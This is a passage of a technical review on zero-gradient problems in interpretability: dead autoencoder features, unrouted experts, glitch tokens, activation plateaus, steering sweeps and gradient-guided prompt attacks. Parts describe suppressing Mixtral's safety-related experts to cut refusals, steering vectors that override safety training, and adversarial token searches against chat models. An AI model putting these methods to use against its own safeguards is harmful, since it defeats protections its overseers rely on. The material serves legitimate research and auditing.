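where the second term, the sparsity penalty, keeps most features at zero on any given input. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept, such as Arabic script. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

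Many features never activate. The table gives dead-feature rates from Gao and colleagues and three other papers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) covers dictionaries built for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) covers two small language models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) also covers models of images, proteins and genomes.

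| Source | Model | Dictionary | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million features | 2% |
| | | 4 million features | 35% |
| | | 34 million features | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT models | No remedy | Up to 90% |
| | GPT-4 | 16 million features, auxiliary loss and matched starting weights | 7% |
| Brzozowski and Chung | Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 features, no remedy | About 20% |
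| | | 4,096 features, aligned training | Near 0% |
| Simon and colleagues | ESM3 (proteins), layer 24 | No remedy | About 75% |
| | | Auxiliary loss | About 25% |
| | | Mean-centring | Near 0% |

Rates of dead features depend on what counts as dead. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not activate once in ten million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives an activation rate below 0.01% as an example cut-off, but adds that the cut-off should depend on the setting. A cut-off of 0.01% would be far too high for one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, where a group of mostly interpretable features typically fired on about 0.001% of tokens. Another group in that dictionary fired about once in ten million tokens, and almost none of its features were interpretable. A dictionary can therefore waste much of its capacity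 on features that are not technically dead.

### Why features die

One cause is the sparsity penalty, which pushes a feature's activation down whenever it fires. Only a useful direction d_i pushes it back up, so a feature that starts with a random direction may be switched off before its direction becomes useful. The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes this as "a constant struggle" in training.

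Simon and colleagues found another cause of dead features that acts before training begins. In some models, a few activations are large and nearly constant on every input. If one of them is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1, a feature whose starting weight on it is 0.01 receives +10 from it and fires on every input, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 receives −10 and never fires.

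They measure the problem by γ, the size of the average activation vector divided by the size of its typical variation. If the starting weights are random, the share of features with a negative pre-activation on all of 100,000 test inputs should be about

Φ(−4.26 / γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 1 in 100,000 for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3. With TopK, features also die because others always outrank them. For γ = 15 and a rule that keeps 64 of 8,192 features, the corresponding formula gives 98%, which matches the rate Simon and colleagues measured on AlphaFold3 before training. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ ranked the death rates well, with a correlation of 0.82 for negative pre-activations and 0.89 for TopK. Language models tend to have low γ, and GPT-2 had almost no dead features.

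### Reviving dead features

#### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues gave dead features new weights during training:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead feature, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
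4. Point both the decoder direction and the encoder weights towards that input. Make the encoder weights a fifth as long as the average for live features, and set the feature's bias c_i to zero.
5. Clear Adam's running averages for the changed weights.

Resampling works without a gradient because it moves the weights directly out of the flat region. The short encoder weights limit the disturbance by making the new feature fire only weakly at first. Even so, the loss jumped after each resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that very large autoencoders could still have more than 50% dead features.

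#### Ghost gradients

That issue proposed ghost gradients, which use a relaxation:

1. Compute the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ as usual.
2. Run the dead features alone, with e^z in place of ReLU(z), where z is the pre-activation.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the error vector.
4. Measure how far this output is from the error vector, rescale the result to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

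At z = −2, the ReLU has a slope of 0 and the exponential has a slope of 0.135, so the dead feature gets a gradient that can pull it towards whatever the live features fail to explain. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation and often left no dead features. But a month later, Anthropic reported that the method had made little difference in initial experiments on larger models. The team had also found a bug that applied ghost gradients to all features at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the results worse.

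#### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues also train dead features to explain the remaining error, but use only the most promising ones:

1. Compute the error e left by the live features.
2. Select the dead features with the largest pre-activations.
3. Decode these features into an estimate ê of the error.
4. Add a multiple of ‖e − ê‖² to the loss.

They also start each feature with matching encoder and decoder weights. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses a version of the same loss for dictionaries that span several layers.

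Simon and colleagues point out a gap in this method. It normally applies a ReLU to the dead features too, so a feature whose pre-activation is always negative still gets no gradient. Such a feature can recover only if the shared bias b changes enough to raise its pre-activation above zero. When they froze b, these features stayed dead for the whole of training. When b could move, it covered about 99% of the distance to the average activation within 200,000 steps for γ up to 5, but only 50–70% after two million steps for γ of 30 or more. The auxiliary loss did not speed this up. It helped mainly by keeping other features from falling below zero along the way. (The formula in *Cross-Layer TopK* has no ReLU at this point, so that version might reach some of the features that the usual one misses.)

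#### Smoothed thresholds

A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own threshold θ. The feature outputs z if z is above θ and 0 otherwise. Moving θ slightly usually changes no output, so the true gradient with respect to θ is zero. Training therefore uses a form of the straight-through estimator:

1. Run the autoencoder with the real threshold, and penalise the number of active features.
2. When computing gradients, replace the step at θ with a ramp of width ε. If z lies within ε/2 of θ, the slope of the feature count with respect to θ is −1/ε and the slope of the output is −θ/ε. Elsewhere both are 0.
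3. Lower θ if admitting the borderline activations would reduce the reconstruction error by more than the penalty they incur, and raise it otherwise.

With θ = 1 and ε = 0.2, a pre-activation of 0.95 affects the threshold but one of 0.5 does not. The smoothing adjusts borderline features but cannot revive one whose pre-activation always stays far below its threshold. JumpReLU features do die, and Simon and colleagues found that better initialization helps them too.

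#### Better starting points

Their own remedy, mean-centring, sets the shared bias b to the centre of the activations before training. This removes the constant push that made features start out dead. On the protein model ESM3, a centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary four times as large. Centring was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variation. About 58% of features were still dead after training, because TopK could select only those aligned with these few directions. Rescaling all directions to equal variation reduced the dead share to zero.

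Brzozowski and Chung instead require w_i · d_i = 1 for every feature throughout training. They had noticed that features whose encoder and decoder directions were nearly unrelated tended to be meaningless. The constraint leaves the biases free, so a feature could still be always off, but almost none were in their tests.

### Auditing a model with an incomplete dictionary

A dead feature is an unused slot in the dictionary. It doesn't hide a concept, but it leaves less room for features that represent real concepts, and rare concepts are the first to be left out. An auditor who searches for a sabotage feature may therefore find none, even if the model has the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

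They also found a rough rule for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N live features had an even chance of containing a concept that appeared about once in every N tokens. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's 34 million features were live, so its cut-off was near one mention in 12 million tokens. If every feature had been live, the rule would put the cut-off near one in 34 million. The rule may not hold for abstract concepts such as sabotage, whose mentions are harder to count.

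The model may also represent the concept through several features. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Or the concept may lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their 16-million-feature autoencoder, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

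For these reasons, a failed search is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. An auditor with labelled examples can train a probe on the original activations without using the dictionary. Finding a feature for lying is also limited evidence that the model itself lies, because it needs some representation of lying to understand a story about a liar.

### Attribution through a closed ReLU

A live feature may be off on the prompt that a researcher is studying. Let z be its pre-activation, h = ReLU(z) its activation, and M the logit to explain. Suppose z = −2 and M rises by 3 for every unit of h. Then

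∂M/∂h = 3, but ∂M/∂z = 3 × ReLU′(−2) = 0.

The gradient at the feature's output is not zero, because later layers would respond if the feature came on. Templeton and colleagues multiply this gradient by the feature's activation, which gives 3 × 0 = 0. This correctly estimates the effect of turning the feature off, which is what they wanted to know. Attribution patching with a second prompt on which h = 4 would use the same gradient and estimate an effect of 3 × 4 = 12.

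The gradient becomes zero only when backpropagation passes it through the ReLU to earlier components. Suppose an attention head contributes −5 to z and so keeps the feature off. Removing the head would raise z to 3 and increase M by 9, but the head's attribution through this feature is 0.

This applies to ReLU neurons in the model and to dictionaries that researchers insert into its computation. A dictionary that only reads the activations leaves the model's gradients unchanged. But if a researcher differentiates h to find out why one of the dictionary's features is off, the gradient is zero for every earlier component. Differentiating z instead would show the head's contribution of −5.

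Templeton and colleagues checked their attributions against the effects of setting active features to zero, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.8. Neither measure can show what an inactive feature would do if it were active, because that requires switching it on. When Bricken and colleagues gave a small model a list of numbers and fixed its Arabic-script feature at the highest value they had observed, the model's continuation changed to match the feature's interpretation.

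### Experts that the router does not choose

Mixture-of-experts models leave most of their weights unused on each token to save computation. Each of their layers contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that gives every expert a score and runs only the k with the highest scores. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. If S is the set of chosen experts, the layer's output is

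y = Σ_{e∈S} p_e E_e(x),

where E_e(x) is the output of expert e and p_e is its weight, which a softmax computes from the scores.

An unchosen expert does not appear in this sum, so its weights get no gradient from that token. It can still learn from other tokens that the router sends to it, so it is not dead. What the router learns depends on whether the softmax comes before or after the experts are chosen. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and k = 2, Mixtral's method applies the softmax only to the two chosen scores, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The third score then has a gradient of zero, although raising it by just over 0.1 would replace the second expert with the third.

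Other designs apply the softmax to all the scores before choosing. The weights in the example are then 0.57, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.03, and the slope of the output with respect to the third score r_3 is

∂y/∂r_3 = −p_3 × y = −0.19y.

This gradient is nonzero, but it reflects only how a higher third score would shrink the weights of the chosen experts. It does not include E_3(x), so it gives the router no information about whether the third expert would have done better.

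For the same reason, researchers can't learn anything about an unchosen expert from attribution on a single input. The expert's score is zero whether it would have made the model refuse a dangerous request or would have had no effect. To find out what the expert does, researchers have to look at many inputs or change the routing.

*SAFEx* (2025) counts how often each expert is active on ordinary harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless prompts. It repeats the count on several samples of prompts and keeps the experts that rank near the top in every sample, so the result depends less on the choice of prompts.

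*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared counts with gradient-based scores and then suppressed five experts chosen by each method. Suppressing the experts chosen by counts reduced "restricted" responses, presumably refusals, from 24 to 14 out of 100 prompts. Suppressing those chosen by gradients reduced them from 34 to 22, with fewer unintended reversals. It is hard to say which method did better because the starting points differed. Gradients can be useful here because the router chooses most experts at least some of the time over many prompts. However, the experts with the highest gradient scores were mostly in the last layers and overlapped more between harmful and harmless prompts, so they may matter for answering in general rather than for safety.

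### Glitch tokens

Some tokens are in a model's vocabulary but hardly appear in its training text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which drew attention in 2023. When asked to repeat such a glitch token, a model may produce a different word or nonsense.

Glitch tokens resemble dead units during training. A token's row in the input embedding table gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text, so the row of an absent token is never trained. But when an investigator puts the token into a prompt, its embedding affects the output, and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding is generally not zero. A gradient search can therefore find tokens that were barely trained.

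GlitchMiner, which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, introduced, searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to repeat a token t₀, and compute the entropy H of its prediction. Entropy is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers share it.
2. Compute the gradient of H with respect to the embedding of t₀.
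3. Take the 32 untested tokens with the closest embeddings, and estimate the entropy of each as H(t₀) + ∇H · (e_t − e_t₀), where e_t is the embedding of token t.
4. Run the model on the eight tokens with the highest estimates. A token counts as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.
5. Continue from whichever of the eight had the highest actual entropy.

When a model repeats t₀ with high confidence, its output is saturated and the gradient of H is tiny. This does little harm because GlitchMiner uses the gradient only to rank nearby tokens, and the gradient's size does not affect the ranking unless the gradient rounds to zero.

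Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with two methods that choose candidates using only the embeddings. Magikarp looks for unusual statistics, such as very short embedding vectors. GlitchHunter looks for clusters. Li et al. (2024) developed this approach in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* after studying 7,895 glitch tokens. The table gives the number of glitch tokens among each method's first 1,000 and first 2,000 candidates.

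| Model | GlitchHunter | Magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 / 56 | 664 / 935 | 568 / 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B | 61 / 126 | 100 / 186 | 319 / 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 / 180 | 1,000 / 1,893 | 1,000 / 1,839 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 19 | 110 / 130 | 219 / 302 |
| Average of ten models | 40.9 / 93.0 | 553.9 / 885.6 | 612.0 / 980.1 |

After 2,000 candidates, GlitchMiner was ahead of Magikarp on nine of the ten models. Its lead was largest on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, where embedding statistics were a poor guide, and small on most of the others. Magikarp is simpler because it ranks tokens without running the model.

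It is unclear how much of GlitchMiner's success is due to the gradient. Glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so a search that moves from one token to its neighbours would probably find many of them without the gradient. Wu and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, the batch size and the starting token, but did not report a version that chose among the neighbours at random. Searching the whole vocabulary instead of the neighbours made the results much worse. This could be because the gradient is reliable only for short moves, or because much of the benefit comes from staying near known glitch tokens.

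Entropy can miss a token that the model confidently mistakes for another. But the vocabulary is a fixed list, so every token can be checked. For Llama 3.1, this would mean asking the model to repeat each of about 128,000 tokens.

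## Steering vectors and probes where small activation changes do nothing

A language model can ignore a small change to its activations even when no single unit is dead or saturated. The running sum that each token position carries through the layers is called the residual stream. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to this stream at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + c × v,

where h is the activation, v the steering vector and c the dose. In many models the output hardly responds until the change reaches a certain size, and then it responds abruptly. A gradient describes only what happens when c is close to zero, so a researcher who relies on it, or who tries only small doses, may discard a vector that works.

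### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one prompt's activation to another's in small steps. One prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", and the other had "in" as its last word. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer.
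2. Run the first prompt again with A + α(B − A) in place of A, for 50 values of α from 0 to 1.
3. Measure how far the activation after the last layer moves from its original value.

For three pairs of dissimilar prompts in the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed nearly constant except for a jump near the middle. For three pairs with similar endings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is divided into stable regions, also called activation plateaus, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

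They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. In models with random weights, the typical curve was almost a straight line. The jump became steeper as training progressed and was steeper in larger models of the same family. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

Stable regions seem to be much larger than the linear pieces of a network. In a ReLU network, a linear piece is a set of inputs that activate the same units, so the output changes linearly within it. Qwen2 has gates that work in a similar way. Between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign but the output jumped only once, so the flatness can't come from a single closed gate.

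The slope inside a plateau is usually small but not zero. Computing it more precisely helped with the ballot readers but would not help here, because the slope is already correct at that point and doesn't predict the jump.

### Directions that leave a plateau sooner

The size of a plateau depends on the direction. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report: Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations towards random directions and found that the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used the same kind of rotation to find out whether models treat the directions of meaningful concepts specially:

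a(α) = cos α × a + sin α × ‖a‖ × d,

where a is the activation and d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. The rotation keeps the activation's length the same, so only its direction can affect the output. They rotated activations after an early layer and recorded the smallest angle at which the activation near the end of the model had moved by more than a set amount.

Theory suggests that a push along one concept's direction should move activations off the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two concepts' directions. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles, so each active concept slightly activates others. The model would then have to suppress this scattered noise but let through a strong signal for a single concept.

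Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by mixing pairs of directions and fitting the equation

u₁^p + u₂^p = 1.

Here u₁ is the component of the push along the first direction, divided by the push needed along that direction alone, and u₂ is the same for the second direction. If p = 2 and both directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture needs as large a push as either direction alone. For other values of p, the push must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. The last column of the table gives the extra push this formula implies, measured by the sine of the angle.

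| Direction in Gemma-2-9B | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Feature of a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Steering vector from an unsupervised search | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Direction of greatest variation in the activations | 1.97 | −0.5% |

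The differences are small but consistent. The result for single-concept directions held in six models, and p fell from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers rotated these directions towards random ones. The true effect may be larger, because such directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the features, but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions moderately misaligned with them. A high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature, because when the researchers searched for directions with a high p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

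The control with unrelated prompts is important. Heimersheim and Mendel had also reported that some directions were more sensitive than random ones, but Heimersheim later lost confidence in that result because the choice of baseline might explain much of it. It is unclear why this study found plateaus in a Gemma model and Janiak and colleagues did not, though the two studies changed the activations in different ways.

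### Learned error correction or a by-product?

Models might learn plateaus to correct errors, or plateaus might be a by-product of the normalisation and nonlinear functions in every layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, tested these components in GPT-2 Large. As they moved between two prompts, they held the outputs of all attention blocks at their average values, and the plateaus hardly changed. When they did the same to the MLP blocks, which contain the model's neurons, the plateaus disappeared. A version of the model without normalisation had almost the same plateaus, but it was fine-tuned from a normalised model, so it may have kept behaviour learned with normalisation.

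The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. A modest effect per layer is enough to produce this. If every layer shrank a small deviation by 10%, only about 4% of it would remain after 30 layers.

These results rule out saturated attention as the main cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large and suggest that plateaus can exist without normalisation. Plateaus do require the nonlinear functions in the MLP blocks, but the untrained models that Janiak and colleagues tested also have these functions, and their curves were almost straight. The by-product explanation is therefore incomplete, because training has to arrange the weights so that plateaus form.

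It is harder to show that this arrangement exists to correct errors. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus around real activations but not around random ones with the same mean and covariance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports weaker plateaus around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features.

In larger models, the contrast is less simple. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that a single layer was about as insensitive around synthetic activations as around real ones. Over several layers, however, a band of high sensitivity separated pairs of real activations but usually not pairs of synthetic ones. Synthetic activations also grew in length at an unusual rate at first, then gradually behaved more like real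 ones in later layers.

This gradual return is consistent with error correction, but also with a model that moves any unusual activation back towards familiar ones without treating individual concepts specially. The values of p above 2 are only modest evidence against that alternative. There is good evidence that plateaus are learned, but weaker evidence for what they do.

### Dose–response sweeps

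A dose–response sweep applies the same vector at many doses and records the model's behaviour and whether its text is still coherent at each one. Finlayson and colleagues show why the dose matters: they found one stable region for refusing and another for complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its answer, far enough to enter the refusal region, it refused. Steering usually applies a lower dose at every token.

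They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese and compared four ways of choosing the dose. The table gives the percentage of next tokens in each language. The rest were neutral, such as punctuation.

| Dose | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the averages | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
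| Best single dose on 1,000 examples | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Adapted to each activation | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each activation | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The adaptive method measures how quickly the output changes along a circular path through the activation, then picks the dose that reaches the flattest point of the neighbouring region. Like integrated gradients, it uses slopes at many points along a long path. This keeps the vector from undershooting or overshooting the region. Most of the improvement comes from tuning a single dose, and adapting the dose raises the share of Chinese by only one to three percentage points. The results support the idea that steering moves activations between regions, but the flattest point is often not the best point to steer to.

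A sweep over steering strengths that stops too early can even give the wrong sign for a vector's effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a vector for eagerness to use tools that worsened performance at intermediate strengths but produced a new, stable behaviour at high ones. Vectors for autonomy and deference worked better as strength increased, until the output collapsed. Two others, for persistence and risk calibration, only suppressed the model's habit of asking the user and never produced a different action, even at higher strengths.

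Some dose–response curves are nearly straight. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation for each of five moral concerns in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the layer where steering worked best. Individual responses could still have thresholds. If ten prompts switch abruptly, one at each whole-number dose from 1 to 10, the share that has switched still rises by a tenth per unit. Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works on average, but its effect differs between samples and is unreliable for many behaviours.

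*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fits curves that rule out a response proportional to the dose. The slope therefore depends on which doses are tested, and it is of little use once the effect has reached its ceiling. The paper instead compares the doses needed to produce the same effect.

Researchers can't reliably skip the sweep by inspecting the vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that steering success was not meaningfully related to the distance between the activations of positive and negative examples.

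### Searching with long vectors

A sweep needs a vector to start with. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, find vectors without specifying a behaviour beforehand:

1. Choose an early layer, a later layer and a length R.
2. Add a random vector of length R at the early layer.
3. Measure how far the activations at the later layer move.
4. Use the gradient of this distance to adjust the vector, keep its length at R, and repeat.

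The fixed length solves a zero-gradient problem. Let D(v) be the squared distance that the later activations move when v is added. D(0) is zero, and a squared distance can't be negative, so D has its minimum at v = 0 and its gradient there is exactly zero. For small v,

D(v) ≈ ‖Jv‖²,

where J is the table of slopes of the later activations with respect to v. A researcher could use this approximation to find the direction with the largest effect per small step, and then lengthen it. In a reply to comments on Mack and Turner's post, one test of this shortcut came out badly: on a prompt about bomb-making in Qwen-1.8B, the first few such directions did nothing interesting at any length. It was an informal test on one prompt, but it suggests that the best directions for small steps may differ from the best ones for large steps. The full search also uses gradients, but it computes them at a distance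 R from the original activation, where they can reveal effects beyond the plateau.

With a suitable R, a single prompt was enough to find vectors that overrode safety training, brought out planted behaviours and revealed hidden abilities. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording. But R can also be too large. A commenter who tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B found that the output became highly repetitive once the vector exceeded a critical length.

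The search does not find a unique direction for a behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) started from one vector found this way and generated many others at right angles to it with very similar effects.

### When a learned intervention does too much

Large changes can also produce effects the model would not produce on its own. Tanyel and Ayvaz study this problem in *Whose Effect Is It?* using distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a direction d and copies only the part of an activation along d from a source prompt to a target prompt. If Δ is the source activation minus the target activation, DAS adds d(d · Δ) to the target activation. Activation patching of the whole state adds Δ and involves no learning, so they use it as the reference.

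DAS can exceed this reference, for example, through an attention head that gives the position only a small weight α. The position's attention score must rise by about log(1/α) before the weight becomes large. A rise of exactly log(1/α) brings the weight to 1/(2 − α), or about one half. For a weight of 0.001, this rise is about 6.9, and half of it brings the weight only to about 0.03.

Let k be the direction in the activation that the head reads, scaled so that the score changes by k · Δ when the whole activation is copied. DAS changes the score by (k · d)(d · Δ) instead. Suppose k has length 1, Δ has length 20, and the two are at right angles. Copying the whole activation then leaves the score unchanged, and the weight stays at 0.001. But if d lies halfway between k and Δ, the change is 0.707 × 14.14 = 10, which raises the weight to 0.96. DAS has turned a difference that the head ignores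 into one that it reads. (The calculation treats the score as linear in the activation, so it can exaggerate the effect of large changes.)

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which Qwen2.5-0.5B processes a movie review. Copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the entire prompt, whereas DAS had 86%. Freezing the attention weights removed 89% of the DAS effect.

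Across six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when another location was patched at the same time. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4%, but a tenth were above 43%. The log(1/α) rule explains how such effects can arise, but it does not reliably predict where they occur. A score based on the rule did no better than simple measures such as the size of the change in the activation.

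The training objective causes much of the excess. DAS usually rewards any increase in the probability of the desired answer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of whole-state patching instead, most of the excess disappeared.

These experiments copied activations between prompts, so the percentages do not apply to steering. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which freezing attention reduced the performance of refusal steering by only about 9%. The objection still applies to Mack and Turner's search, which also rewards larger effects. A commenter on their post points out that optimising an embedded prompt can make even an untrained network output a chosen fact. But the search does not target a particular behaviour, and it found behaviours that researchers had planted.

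### Probes and causal effects

Adding c times a steering vector v changes the reading of a probe with weights w by c × (w · v), whether or not the change affects the later layers. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for sad reviews and −1 for happy ones, and the second is always 0. A probe can read the sentiment perfectly from the first number, but if the later layers use only the second, changing the first never affects the output. Changing the second number does affect the output, but the probe gives it no weight because it never varies in the examples.

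Another possibility is a plateau, where the later layers use the first number but respond only when it changes by a large amount. A small dose would not distinguish this case from one in which they do not use the number at all.

In real models, some properties can be read from the activations but have little effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a study in which a linear probe could read moral framing from a pretrained model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied 24 families of concepts and found that steering failed for some that were present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output. Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to whether steering will work. In the 35B model, a probe explained 79.5% of the variation in risk calibration and 73.7% in deference, yet steering worked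 for deference and failed for risk calibration.

Conversely, a probe can miss a steering vector that changes the model's behaviour. If the probe's weights point along one of the code-writing vectors, adding another code-writing vector at right angles to it makes the model start to write code but doesn't change the probe's output at that layer.

When a steering vector works, comparing it with other vectors of the same length can help show whether its direction matters or only its size. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) made this comparison because its steering vectors were much larger than natural changes in the activations. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had a normalised effect of 0.82, while the four comparison vectors had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. The direction therefore mattered as well as the size, although a second model was less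 selective.

Another test changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. This means the vector had partly pushed the model towards a particular word rather than towards whichever answer was correct. A dose–response sweep alone would not have shown this.

To test whether the model uses information at a location, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the learned direction's effect with the effect of patching the whole state there. Whole-state patching replaces the activation from one prompt with the activation from another, so it crosses any plateau boundary between the two, and it uses no learned direction that could exaggerate the effect. A zero result still applies only to those prompts and that location. The model may carry the same information elsewhere, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patch each location together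 with a second one.

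## Prompts found by brute force that gradient search missed

A prompt can change only in whole tokens, unlike an activation, which a researcher can change by any amount. Gradients can still suggest which token to change, but in a 2023 test, gradient-guided searches missed most of the prompts that researchers had already found by brute force.

### The estimated effect of a token swap

The list with a single 1 that picks out a token's row in the embedding table is called a one-hot vector, and the row is the token's embedding, e. Let L be a loss that is low when the model produces the output an attacker wants, and let ∇L be its slopes with respect to e. By the chain rule, the slope for the one-hot entry of token v is

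∇L · e_v,

so one backward pass gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary. The estimated effect of replacing the current token u with v is the difference between two of these slopes:

L(v) − L(u) ≈ ∇L · (e_v − e_u).

This assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings, which may be far apart. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is at (0, 0), and the loss at (x, y) is (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². At the current token, the loss is 2 and its slopes in x and y are both −2.

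| Token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −4 | −2 |
| B | (4, 0) | −8 | +8 |
| C | (3, 3) | −12 | +6 |

The estimate ranks C first and A last, but A is the only token that lowers the loss. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that this kind of ranking mixes up direction and distance, so a distant token can rank first even if it is poorly aligned with the gradient. The paper proposes prioritizing direction. That would put A ahead of B, but A and C lie in exactly the same direction, so an attacker would have to run the model to tell them apart.

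### Tasks with a known solution

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two existing attacks could make chat models produce toxic text by changing up to 30 tokens of the prompt. ARCA works on one token position at a time and uses gradients to decide which tokens to try. GBDA searches over smooth mixtures of tokens. Against Vicuna, a model fine-tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

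Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues adapted the method of Zimmermann and colleagues, who had planted harmful images to see whether an attack would find them. They built tasks for GPT-2, a small older model, as follows:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia.
2. Put every possible token sequence of a given length in front of it, or a random million of them, and record what GPT-2 writes next.
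3. Keep the text if GPT-2 almost always continues it in the same way but occasionally does something else. "Barack", for example, is nearly always followed by "Obama", but an opening bracket just before the name can make GPT-2 write a closing bracket.
4. Make the rarest continuation the target, and run the attack to find a sequence that produces it.

The target's probability was fixed at one in a million. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each method solved, first with the same number of tokens as the known solution and then with more.

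| Tokens allowed | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 100 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 times as many | 100 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| 5 times as many | 100 | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 times as many | 100 | 30.6 | 9.5 |

Brute force solved every task because the tasks came from its results, so the table tests only the two attacks. Both did poorly. Random guessing would solve such a task after about a million tries on average, which is feasible on GPT-2, yet ARCA missed more than two-thirds of the tasks even with ten times the tokens. ARCA's failure against Vicuna was therefore little evidence that Vicuna was robust.

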